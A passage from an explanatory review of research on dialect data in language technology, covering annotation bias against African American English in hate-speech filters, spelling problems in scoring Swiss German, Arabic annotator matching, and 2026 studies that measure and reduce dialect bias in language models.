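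Training on formal Québec text also lowered CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no reading questions in standard French from 56.2 to 37.7, not far above the 33.3 it would get by always answering yes. The test had only 178 questions, but scores on it fell for all three models in the 2025 study. Replacing half of a mixed Québec corpus with standard French raised the score from 40.8 to 50.1 without reducing the gain on Québec expressions. Standard text helped limit forgetting here, whereas in the Swiss and Yorùbá experiments it lowered dialect scores.

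Khan and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original models frozen, which may have limited what the larger models could learn. The models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than those most people now use. Still, the largest model achieved the study's best score for Québec expressions, 39.1, without any Québec training.

### Gains and gaps compared

The table lists the experiments that scored two groups or a set of varieties under both conditions. For Québec French, it shows how the dialect's position relative to the standard changed.

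| Data added | Effect on the dialect | Effect on the standard or another dialect | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish, 30 hours for each dialect | Ulster WER 37.4 → 26.3 | Munster WER 30.7 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 6.3 points (22% → 32%) |
| Irish, 30 hours of Ulster | Ulster WER 37.4 → 31.0 | Munster WER 30.7 → 25.8 | 6.7 → 5.2 points (22% → 20%) |
| Irish, 30 hours of Munster | Ulster WER 37.4 → 34.5 | Munster WER 30.7 → 23.6 | 6.7 → 10.9 points (22% → 46%) |
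| Swiss German, about 34 hours of Valais | Valais BLEU 61.2 → 70.6 | Hardly any change in other regions | With Zürich, about 11 → 2 points |
| DialectBench parsing, each variety's own data | Average score 61.6 → 76.2 | Included in the average | 15.7% → 26.4% |
| DialectBench part-of-speech labels, each variety's own data | Average score 69.5 → 89.8 | Included in the average | 6.7% → 6.2% |
| Québec French, formal text, CroissantLLM | +8.2 | +2.0 | Dialect gains 6.2 points on the standard |
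| Québec French, formal text, Qwen2.5 14B | −2.2 | −0.9 | Dialect loses 1.3 points to the standard |
| Québec French, informal text, average of nine models | −4.0 | +5.0 | Dialect loses 9.0 points to the standard |

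## Errors that come from labels, spelling and scoring

These experiments measure gains and gaps as differences between scores, and each score compares a system's output with labels, transcripts or translations that people wrote. If annotators misjudge a dialect, or if the scorer accepts only one of several correct forms, the measured gap will be wrong. A system trained on the same material will also learn the annotators' mistakes.

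### Harmless tweets with offensive labels

Developers train hate-speech filters on posts that people have marked as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets, both labelled by online workers. One has about 25,000 tweets, which its makers found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and the other has about 100,000. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a filter on each collection.

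Among tweets that the workers had labelled harmless, the first filter flagged 46.3% of those in African American English (AAE) as offensive, but 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English, meaning English with words typical of white users. The second filter flagged 26.0% of the harmless AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones.

The ordinary accuracy score does not show this at all. The first filter agreed with the workers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so by this measure it favours AAE speakers by almost 7 points. The workers had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a filter that flags almost everything in AAE will score well on them.

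Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels depended on more than the words by having new workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. The table shows how often the workers answered yes for AAE tweets.

| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
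| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the text alone cannot explain the higher ratings. However, three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels change with what annotators know about the writer, but it does not show which labels are right.

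Some annotators don't understand the dialect. One person who labelled tweets without set criteria for *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) rated their own confidence at 2 out of 5 because much of the AAE was hard to follow. Other annotators understand the dialect but dislike it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a later study by Sap's team, in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

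### More tweets or better labels

If annotators make the same mistake every time, a larger corpus can make a filter less fair. Suppose AAE speakers write 1,000 harmless tweets, and annotators label 200 of them offensive because of one word that AAE speakers use harmlessly. A filter trained on a small sample learns this pattern imperfectly and flags 100 of the 200, while a filter trained on a large sample flags all 200. The larger sample cuts the error rate measured against the annotators' labels from 10% to zero, but it doubles the share of these harmless tweets that the filter flags, from 10% to 20%.

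Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, built a larger corpus of 134,457 real tweets by combining the two collections that Sap's team had studied with two others. They used it to train the language model BERT as a filter.

| Training and test data | AAE tweets | AAE tweets labelled toxic | Other tweets labelled toxic | Harmless AAE tweets flagged |
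|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | 4,878 | 98% | 80% | 30.8% |
| Larger collection | 1,265 | 84% | 26% | 22.9% |
| All four pooled | 6,205 | 94% | 36% | 30.0% |

The pool had almost five times as many AAE tweets as the larger collection, but the filter trained on it wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones. A simpler filter, based on single words and word pairs, wrongly flagged 23.5% of harmless AAE tweets when trained on the larger collection and 38.5% when trained on the pool. These rates are imprecise and hard to compare, because they come from different test sets, with only 17 harmless AAE tweets in the larger collection's and a few dozen in the pool's. The simpler filter improved slightly on another measure, flagging AAE tweets 3.4 times as often as others when trained on the larger collection and 2.9 times as often when trained on the pool. The results are good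 evidence that pooling failed to remove the bias, but weaker evidence that it made the bias worse.

Halevy and colleagues also read the 17 AAE tweets on which their improved filter disagreed with the annotators' labels in one run. They judged six of those labels to be mistaken, including the toxic label on a tweet about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day.

Correcting such labels seems to work better than adding more of them. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. When a filter classified the rewrite as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them. The table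 compares the result of this relabelling with that of the best other method for reducing false flags on AAE, which kept the original labels but trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model.

| Training data | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by African Americans flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
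| Hardest third, original labels | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The difference between African American and white authors fell from 5.4 points to 3.7 with corrected labels, but hardly changed with the hardest third. However, changing 954 AAE labels to harmless would probably lower the flagging rate somewhat whichever tweets were chosen, so the fairest comparison would be with 954 chosen at random.

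The test labels also remained uncorrected. If a harmless tweet is labelled "toxic" in the test set, a filter that correctly clears it is still marked wrong. The small drop in the corrected filter's overall score, from 92.3 to 91.6, may therefore not be a real loss. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since its training data probably contained little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

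### Matching annotators to varieties of Arabic

Arabic annotators can misread a post because the same words mean different things in different countries. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, give the example of a phrase that wishes someone good health in Levantine dialects but means "go to hell" in Moroccan. *Zamel* is a slur in Morocco and a type of singing in Yemen. Bergman and Diab argue that Arabic is better described as a family of languages than as one language with dialects, and they compare Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to Spanish and Romanian. They use the term "varieties" because "languages" would understate how closely connected they are.

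Researchers at Meta sampled about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had already judged whether each post was hateful enough to delete, and experts on the country it came from then judged it too. The Morocco-based annotators agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient with Moroccan posts than with those from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

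This supports having people who know the variety label the posts, but some of the advantage on Moroccan posts may come from more consistent reference labels. The Moroccan experts agreed with one another on 92% of posts, while the Egyptian experts agreed on only 64%, and an outsider can't closely match experts who disagree among themselves.

*Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater, 2024) examines 15 datasets whose makers had assigned sentences to Arabic speakers for labelling without regard to dialect. A program scored each sentence from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal. In eight of the 12 datasets that concerned tasks such as sentiment or hate speech, annotators were less likely to agree unanimously on more dialectal sentences. No model can reliably predict inconsistent labels,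 so a system tested on such data will tend to score worse on dialect however well it has learned.

Agreement between annotators does not prove that a label is right. One strongly dialectal comment contained the standard Arabic for "you insect", and all three annotators called it hate speech. They could have done so without understanding the rest of the comment. Agreement fell most consistently for labels such as "not offensive", perhaps because ruling out an insult requires understanding the whole sentence. Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, so they could not confirm that unfamiliarity with a dialect caused the disagreement.

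Matching is also hard because many sentences do not belong to a single dialect. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) had 33 people from 11 countries judge 978 dialect tweets, and found that 56% could have come from more than one region and 12% from any of the five regions studied. This overlap weakens the comparison to Spanish and Romanian, at least in writing, which hides differences in pronunciation. But the annotators judged only whether someone from their country could have written the tweet, not what it would mean there. Syrians and Moroccans could both accept the phrase about good health, for example, and it could still need opposite labels in the two countries.

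As a cheaper compromise, the 2024 study proposes sending only strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers of the dialect. In six of the 15 datasets, more than half the sentences were so close to the standard that any Arabic speaker could probably label them. Strongly dialectal sentences are also the easiest to assign to a dialect.

Recent datasets vary in how closely they match contributors to dialects. Syrians who had lived in Saudi Arabia for years produced the Saudi part of *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025). For *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), native speakers translated the problems, but a Palestinian Arabic speaker did the final validation in all five dialects. The three annotators of *AraHopeCorpus* (2026) were fluent in several dialects and labelled comments across them. These choices may have done no harm, but Bergman and Diab warn that people can overestimate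 their passive knowledge of other dialects, such as the Egyptian Arabic that many Arabs pick up from the media.

### One word with several correct spellings

A Swiss German speaker may write "are" as *si* or *sy*, and both are correct. The word error rate (WER) accepts only the spelling in the reference. Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography*, give three versions of one sentence. With the first as the reference, the error rates are:

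| Sentence | Meaning | WER |
|---|---|---|
| *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde* | Six staff were treated for injuries | 0% |
| *Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde* | The same | 43% |
| *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde* | Six staff were punished because of injuries | 14% |

Three harmless respellings add three times as much to the error score as replacing "treated" with "punished". Variable spelling also makes training less efficient, because a word spelled *si* in some texts and *sy* in others gives the model fewer examples of each spelling.

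*A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (Blaschke, Schütze and Plank, 2023) reports that some corpora keep the spellings that speakers improvise, some use phonetic transcription, and others convert the dialect into the spelling of a related standard language. Conversion makes scoring more consistent, but the evaluation no longer tests whether a system can write dialect, which many German dialect speakers want systems to do. An evaluator can instead accept several spellings, but only if somebody can list the acceptable ones.

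To see how well translation scores cope, Aepli and colleagues collected machine translations from English into the dialects of Bern and Zürich that native speakers had rated as perfect. They paired translations of the same sentence that differed in spelling (A and B), and altered the meaning of one to make a third version (C). If s is the score that a metric gives, the metric passes when

|s_A − s_B| < min(s_A, s_B) − s_C

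A metric passes if the gap between its scores for the two good translations is smaller than the gap between the lower of those scores and its score for the mistranslation. BLEU passed 13.5% of the time for Bern and 19.4% for Zürich. Even chrF, which compares characters, passed only 12.1% and 14.5% of the time. COMET-22, a language model trained to predict human ratings, passed 24.3% and 30.6% of the time.

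The paper compares these results with a random success rate of 50%, which is too high. A metric that scored at random would rank C last in a third of cases, and in about half of those the gap between C and the middle score would be the larger of the two gaps. It would therefore pass about 17% of the time. BLEU and chrF pass at roughly that rate, while COMET-22 does better than chance but still fails about 70% of the time.

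The scores are more useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on single sentences partly cancel out. When native speakers clearly preferred one of two systems, BLEU scored that system higher 74% of the time. This does not show that BLEU can reliably measure a dialect gap, because all those systems translated into Swiss German and faced the same spelling problem. In a comparison with Standard German, the problem would distort only the Swiss German scores.

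A corpus can improve scoring. When the team continued pretraining COMET's underlying language model on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web, the pass rate of their own version of COMET rose from 22.1% to 32.0% for Bern and from 23.4% to 34.7% for Zürich.

### Correct transcripts with high error rates

Scoring Swiss German speech against Standard German text avoids the spelling problem but can count correct transcripts as wrong. One SwissDial sentence begins with the Standard German word *derzeit* ("currently"). When the speakers put the sentence into dialect, the one from St. Gallen said *zur Ziit* and the one from Bern said *momentan*. A recogniser that turns these into the Standard German *zur Zeit* and *momentan* is correct both times. But when the reference is *derzeit*, *momentan* counts as one error and *zur Zeit* as two (a substitution and an insertion), so the recogniser appears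 to work less well for the St. Gallen speaker.

Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, use this example to explain why they tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on only 500 SwissDial sentences per dialect. They chose the sentences whose dialect text was most similar to the Standard German. This removes many false errors, but also sentences where the dialect is furthest from the standard and real errors are most likely. The error rate ranged from 16.9% for Graubünden to 29.7% for Valais. Because each dialect had only one speaker and its own selection of sentences, these differences may reflect how literally each speaker translated as well as how well Whisper handled the dialect.

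Reference transcripts can also leave out words that people said. In a recording from the Bernese parliament, a speaker says *und das isch schlächt* ("and that is bad"). Whisper wrote *Und das ist schlecht*, which is correct, but its error rate is 33% because the official minutes omit "and". On the whole parliamentary test set, Whisper's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 27.8% for an older model trained on the same parliament's minutes. Dolev and colleagues suspect that such models learned to copy the minutes' omissions. Part of the benefit of training on that corpus would then come from imitating how the minutes were edited.

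The team also tested Whisper on about 30 minutes of practice clinical interviews, where its error rate was between 33% and 37%. Twenty-eight German or Swiss German speakers compared 119 of its sentences with human translations and rated how well Whisper preserved the meaning, giving it an average of 4.36 out of 5. Whisper's output may therefore differ from the reference in a third of its words and still keep most of the meaning.

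WER can also be too lenient, because an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss the errors that matter most in a clinic. Whisper changed "something small" to "something huge", reversing the meaning with one wrong word, and changed a patient's waking time from 6.15 to 4.15. In four of 16 transcripts it added a sentence or phrase that nobody had said. Where one interviewee was describing her mother's death, the transcript includes the phrase "my wife, whom I loved so much".

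Scoring errors can create an apparent gap between varieties and then make it seem to close. Suppose a recogniser mishears 10% of words in both varieties, and fine-tuning teaches it only the dialect corpus's spelling habits. If spelling differences count as errors, the dialect's measured error rate starts higher and falls after fine-tuning, even though the recogniser still mishears 10% of words.

| | Standard | Dialect before | Dialect after |
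|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct words, spelled differently | 0% | 15% | 3% |
| Measured WER | 10% | 25% | 13% |

The measured gap falls from 15 points to 3, although the recogniser recognises dialect speakers' words exactly as well as before. Ratings by native speakers would reveal this, and a test on recordings that another team transcribed by different rules might too. Scoring may also hide a real improvement if a recogniser identifies more words correctly but writes them in a new spelling.

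### Text by outsiders and text seen before

Some dialect text does not come from dialect speakers. In 2020, it emerged that someone who did not speak Scots had created or edited half the articles in the Scots Wikipedia, in what Blaschke and colleagues call a parody of the language. Google had already trained multilingual BERT, the model in the DialectBench comparison, on Wikipedia text that included Scots, so some of what the model learned as Scots was one person's imitation. Two collections of translated software text in Low Saxon, a regional language of northern Germany, contain some Standard German. Word counts for corpora like these overstate how much text is available in the language.

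Scarcity also makes the same text likely to appear in both training and test data, because small corpora often draw on the same few sources. For example, one set of Swiss German chat messages with grammatical labels is part of a larger collection of about 507,000 messages. If a team pretrains a model on the whole collection and tests it on the labelled part, the test text will already have been in the pretraining data.

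Suppose a system scores 80 on the standard variety, 60 on new dialect sentences and 95 on dialect sentences from its training data. If a fifth of the dialect test sentences also appear in the training data, its dialect score will be 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67. The measured gap between the standard variety and the dialect will then be 13 points, although the gap on new sentences is 20.

### How far better corpora would help

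Supporters of dialect corpora can rightly reply that better corpora would avoid several of these faults. Teams can remove repeated sentences, check who wrote a text and hire annotators who know the dialect. Zhou's experiment suggests that correcting wrong labels can help more than keeping them and adjusting the training method. But adding labelled data doesn't always help, because more examples with the same wrong labels can strengthen the error.

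Hiring annotators from the dialect community works less well where dialect speakers disagree among themselves. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) had three native speakers of each Arabic dialect label comments as sexist or not. All the annotators got at least 95% of the control questions right, yet within one dialect the share of comments they labelled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion in tweets, annotator agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Annotators from the AAE-speaking community generally saw more emotion than outsiders did, but outsiders saw more disgust in strongly AAE tweets. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that even comparing insiders with outsiders hides differences within a community over reclaimed slurs. Hiring insiders can prevent misunderstandings, but a majority vote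 among them still overrules some members of the community whose posts will be filtered.

Better corpora also cannot standardize a dialect's spelling when its speakers do not want a standard, as was the case for most speakers in the German dialect survey described earlier. The variation is part of the dialect, and scoring has to allow for it through human ratings or better metrics, which a larger set of transcripts cannot replace.

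Careful annotation is also expensive. Bergman and Diab advise teams that cannot afford good annotation for every variety to cover fewer varieties. This is sensible for a single project, but if every team did this, the dialects with the fewest available annotators could end up with no corpus.

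## Whether training on a dialect changes how its speakers are judged and answered

Even a corpus with none of these faults might help a model process a dialect without making it fairer to the dialect's speakers. In Hofmann's study, the larger models predicted African American English (AAE) better than the smaller ones but were no less prejudiced. This doesn't show whether dialect data reduce bias, because the larger models weren't trained on more AAE. Three studies from 2026 come closer to an answer, because the researchers used dialect data to change how models behave.

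### Eighteen varieties of English

For *DiaLLM* (July 2026), researchers continued pretraining three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using ordinary answers in standard English.

The table shows the scores at each stage. GLUE tests language understanding in standard English, and VALUE is a version of GLUE in AAE. The sentiment and sarcasm tests use British, Indian and Australian English.

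| Model and test | Before | After dialect text | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen, sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| Llama, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Llama, sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
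| Gemma, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| Gemma, sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Gemma, sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 |

Training on the dialect text did not reliably raise dialect scores. Only Qwen clearly improved on the regional tests, all three models got worse on AAE, and Gemma lost almost two thirds of its sarcasm score. The gap between GLUE (standard English) and VALUE (AAE) narrowed in every model, for example from 12.3 points to 8.8 in Qwen, but only because the GLUE score fell further than the VALUE score. Qwen's large gain on AAE came later, from the instruction training.

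This is weak evidence that dialect text is useless. The corpus is mostly formal and semi-formal text such as legal proceedings and academic writing, not a collection of AAE. The published settings (64,000 updates with 512 examples each) imply that the models were trained on the same text many times, which can make a model forget other things. The team did not train a comparison model on the same amount of standard English, so some of the losses may be unrelated to dialect.

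### Understanding a dialect and writing it

The DiaLLM team also wanted models that reply in Australian, Indian or northern British English. They converted standard answers into each variety with Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program that Pan's team used, and fine-tuned the models on the results. Then they compared three kinds of preference training. One of them, DPO, uses pairs in which the dialect answer counts as better than the standard original. The other two, GRPO and GSPO, have the model write several answers and reinforce those with the highest reward:

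dialect score = log(1 + sum of the probabilities that each dialect feature is present)

reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × first similarity score + 0.1 × second similarity score

A classifier estimates the probabilities, and the two similarity scores measure how well the answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer.

The models' understanding, as measured by benchmark scores, depended mainly on continual pretraining and fine-tuning, while preference training mostly changed how their answers read. In Indian English, the variety with the clearest results, the models' answers had almost no dialect features after training on the 20 million tokens. The features appeared only when the team fine-tuned the models on dialect answers. A collection of dialect text may therefore help a model understand a dialect without leading it to write in it.

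GRPO optimized the reward most strongly and achieved the highest dialect score in all three model families. But when the team counted dialect words and constructions with a separate program, Llama and Qwen used the fewest after GRPO. Qwen used 0.87 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.34 after fine-tuning alone. One possible reason is that the dialect score, a sum of probabilities, can rise through many small increases that no reader would notice.

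When annotators picked the most dialectal of Llama's answers, they most often chose DPO's for Indian and northern British English and GSPO's for Australian English, so GRPO again did not come first. However, each variety had only two annotators, and the two for Indian English agreed in just 12% of cases, less than the third expected if they had chosen at random among three answers. The ranking of the methods is therefore unreliable, although the separate count supports the finding that a higher reward did not mean more recognisable dialect.

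The DiaLLM team did not test what the models associate with people who write in these varieties, so a model could improve on every DiaLLM measure and still rate Indian English speakers as less employable.

### The same tweets, apart and together

Covert dialect bias remains common. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports negative associations with AAE and Nigerian Pidgin in nearly all of the ten models tested, regardless of the region the models came from. Most tests of this kind show a model one text at a time, but an employer who uses a model to shortlist candidates may ask it to compare them.

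Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested both situations with the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann's team had used. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first separately and then with both versions together. The size of the bias on each trait is

d = average difference between the two versions' scores / standard deviation of the differences

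By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For DeepSeek-V3, d was on average 52% larger when the model saw both tweets together, and the gap also widened on most traits in the other two models. These are some of the side-by-side scores, with the standard version first and AAE second:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
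| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

Telling the models which tweet was in AAE widened the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This resembles the German results, where calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than the dialect itself did.

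The bias against AAE is clear, but the effect of comparison is less certain. The prompts for separate and side-by-side ratings are both about the tweets' content, but the side-by-side prompt also puts the scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", so some of the increase may come from rating people instead of text. Two other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects than the one in the table. Kondapally and colleagues also cite earlier work in which comparison exaggerated differences between texts in general, and they did not test pairs that differ in something other than dialect.

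### Training for equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which is based on the idea that a score should stay the same if the writer had said the same thing in another dialect. If Llama gave the standard version of a tweet 4 for intelligence, the team trained it to give the AAE version 4 as well. Llama's own score for the standard version served as the label, so nobody had to decide how intelligent the tweet was. Training on about 1,400 examples took an hour.

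When the fine-tuned model rated the tweets separately, the bias shrank on half of the traits and grew on others, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, while its results section reports that bias on both increased. Incoherence and lack of sophistication are safer examples of improvement. When the model rated the tweets side by side, the bias shrank on four traits and grew on eight.

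Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when they were presented separately. Afterwards, it refused 3% to 5%. The scores exclude refusals, so they do not cover the same tweets before and after fine-tuning. Some of the change may come from tweets that the original model refused to rate.

The training carried over poorly from rating tweets separately to rating them side by side, even though the tweets came from the same collection. Kondapally and colleagues did not test other tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, so there is no evidence that the training would help with those. The poor carryover fits Yang's conclusion that single interventions can reduce one measured disparity without resolving the underlying gap.

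A simpler method, instructing the model not to let dialect influence its ratings, sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run. Kondapally and colleagues also warn that similar scores are not enough for fairness, because a model could learn to give similar scores and still treat AAE as inferior in what it writes.

### How models continue an AAE tweet

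A model can also treat AAE as a mistake to fix. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models on 17,479 tweets in AAE. An AI system translated each tweet into standard English, then back into AAE, and three AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000. To test whether the models corrected AAE, the researchers split each tweet in two and had the models choose between an AAE ending and a standard English one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

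Across all the tweets with an AAE beginning, four of the six models chose the standard ending more often. DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time. These results depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. They normally cut where the meaning shifted most, but when they cut every tweet in the middle, all six models chose the AAE ending more often. They attribute this to words that go missing or repeat where a mismatched ending joins the beginning. That is plausible, but it means the choices alone are not enough to show that models correct AAE.

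A measure based on probabilities was more stable. All six models gave the standard endings more probability, even after an AAE beginning. But, as with Cairene and Sa'idi Arabic, this could be simply because the training data contained more standard text. When AAE speakers later read continuations written by the models, they flagged 35% as exaggerated AAE, so the models sometimes overdid the dialect instead of correcting it.

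The audit's sentiment test says more about unequal treatment. The models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and the label should not depend on dialect. To see how much labels change without a change of dialect, one can compare the original tweet with the version translated back into AAE. The published figures give this indirectly:

same label on both AAE versions = same label on all three versions / share of tweets labelled alike in both AAE versions whose standard version also matches

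For Llama 3.1 70B, this is 0.278 / 0.561, or about 50%.

| Model | Same label, AAE and standard | Same label, both AAE versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 85% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 80% | 91% |
| Phi-3 | 78% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 49% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 50% |

In the first four models, changing the dialect altered the label much more often than rewording within AAE did, which is good evidence of unequal treatment. In the last two, the label changed about half the time with either kind of change, so their labels seem unstable whatever the dialect. The audit nevertheless presents these two models as the most sensitive to dialect.

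### Steering a model while it runs

The same researchers tried to reduce the preference for standard English without retraining, by a method called activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, its activations. The researchers ran each model on 7,000 pairs of tweets and calculated the average difference between the activations for AAE and for standard English. They then added a small amount of this difference while the model was running:

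v = average of (activations for AAE − activations for standard English), scaled to length 1

new activations = old activations + β × w × v

Here β is the overall strength and w is the layer's weight. To choose the layers, the researchers added random noise to the AAE words in a text, then restored one layer at a time to see which restorations most favoured AAE endings. They steered the four layers whose restoration had the largest effect.

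On 2,000 new pairs, steering raised the share of AAE endings chosen after AAE beginnings by 18 to 24 percentage points in all six models. The table shows results for three of them, along with the best result from ordinary fine-tuning on the same 7,000 pairs.

| Model | No change | Fine-tuning | Steering | Standard endings after standard beginnings, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% → 88.7% |
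| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% → 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% → 87.7% |

Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent across dialects. In Phi-4, it raised the share of matching labels from 74% to 86%, while fine-tuning raised it to 78%. In a blind comparison of 200 pairs of written continuations, three AAE speakers judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original 10% of the time. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated. All three were members of the research team, but they did not know which continuations were steered.

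At these settings, steering did little harm. The models predicted standard English slightly less well, with perplexity rising by less than 5% in five of them and by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Stronger steering did substantial harm in the two Phi models. At full strength, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending in 70% of the cases where it should have, but its accuracy in choosing standard endings fell from 89% to 68%.

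The researchers did not test whether steering changes what a model associates with AAE speakers. They also warn that anyone could subtract the difference instead of adding it, which might increase the bias.

### Asking for equal treatment

An ordinary label gives the right output for one sentence. A sentence in the MADAR corpus from Tunis comes with its English translation, and a model can learn to translate it perfectly whatever it associates with people from Tunis. The training does not penalise the association. If the team also has the same sentence in Modern Standard Arabic, it can ask for something more:

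loss = task error + λ × |score for the standard version − score for the dialect version|

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces only the task error. The second term penalises the model for rating the two versions differently on, say, the speaker's competence, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Kondapally and colleagues pursued the same aim by giving both versions the same target score. A similar method taught an image generator to treat "kicks" like "sneakers", and the gap almost closed.

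This gives corpus builders a reason to collect matched versions of the same content. A team could reuse SwissDial and MADAR, which already contain them, for fairness training without commissioning new translations. But their sentences may be poorly suited to it. A model trained to rate people equally when they ask the way to a hotel may not do so when they describe their work experience. Training Llama to give equal scores did not carry over reliably even to a new way of presenting the tweets. Matched answers to interview questions would be more useful for a hiring tool.

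The two versions also have to mean the same thing. If a translator makes a rude sentence polite, the model should not rate both as equally polite. Using the standard version's score as the target also carries any mistake the model makes about standard English over to the dialect. Where the right answer is known, as with the sentiment of a text, a correct label for both versions is a better target than the model's score.

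### Speakers who want standard replies

Some dialect speakers do not want a chatbot to use their dialect. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers answered difficult questions about short videos with the help of suggestions in standard English or AAE. Participants relied slightly more on the standard suggestions (d = 0.12), trusted them more (0.19) and found them less frustrating (0.21). They also preferred the standard assistant, and this effect was larger (0.44). Some participants said the AAE assistant sounded like a joke or mocked Black culture, while others found it relatable.

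The AAE suggestions were GPT-4 translations of standard phrases, and participants had not asked for them. The statistics cover only the 399 people who recognised the dialect. The results are therefore good evidence against automatically switching to AAE for factual questions, but they do not show that AAE speakers never want it.

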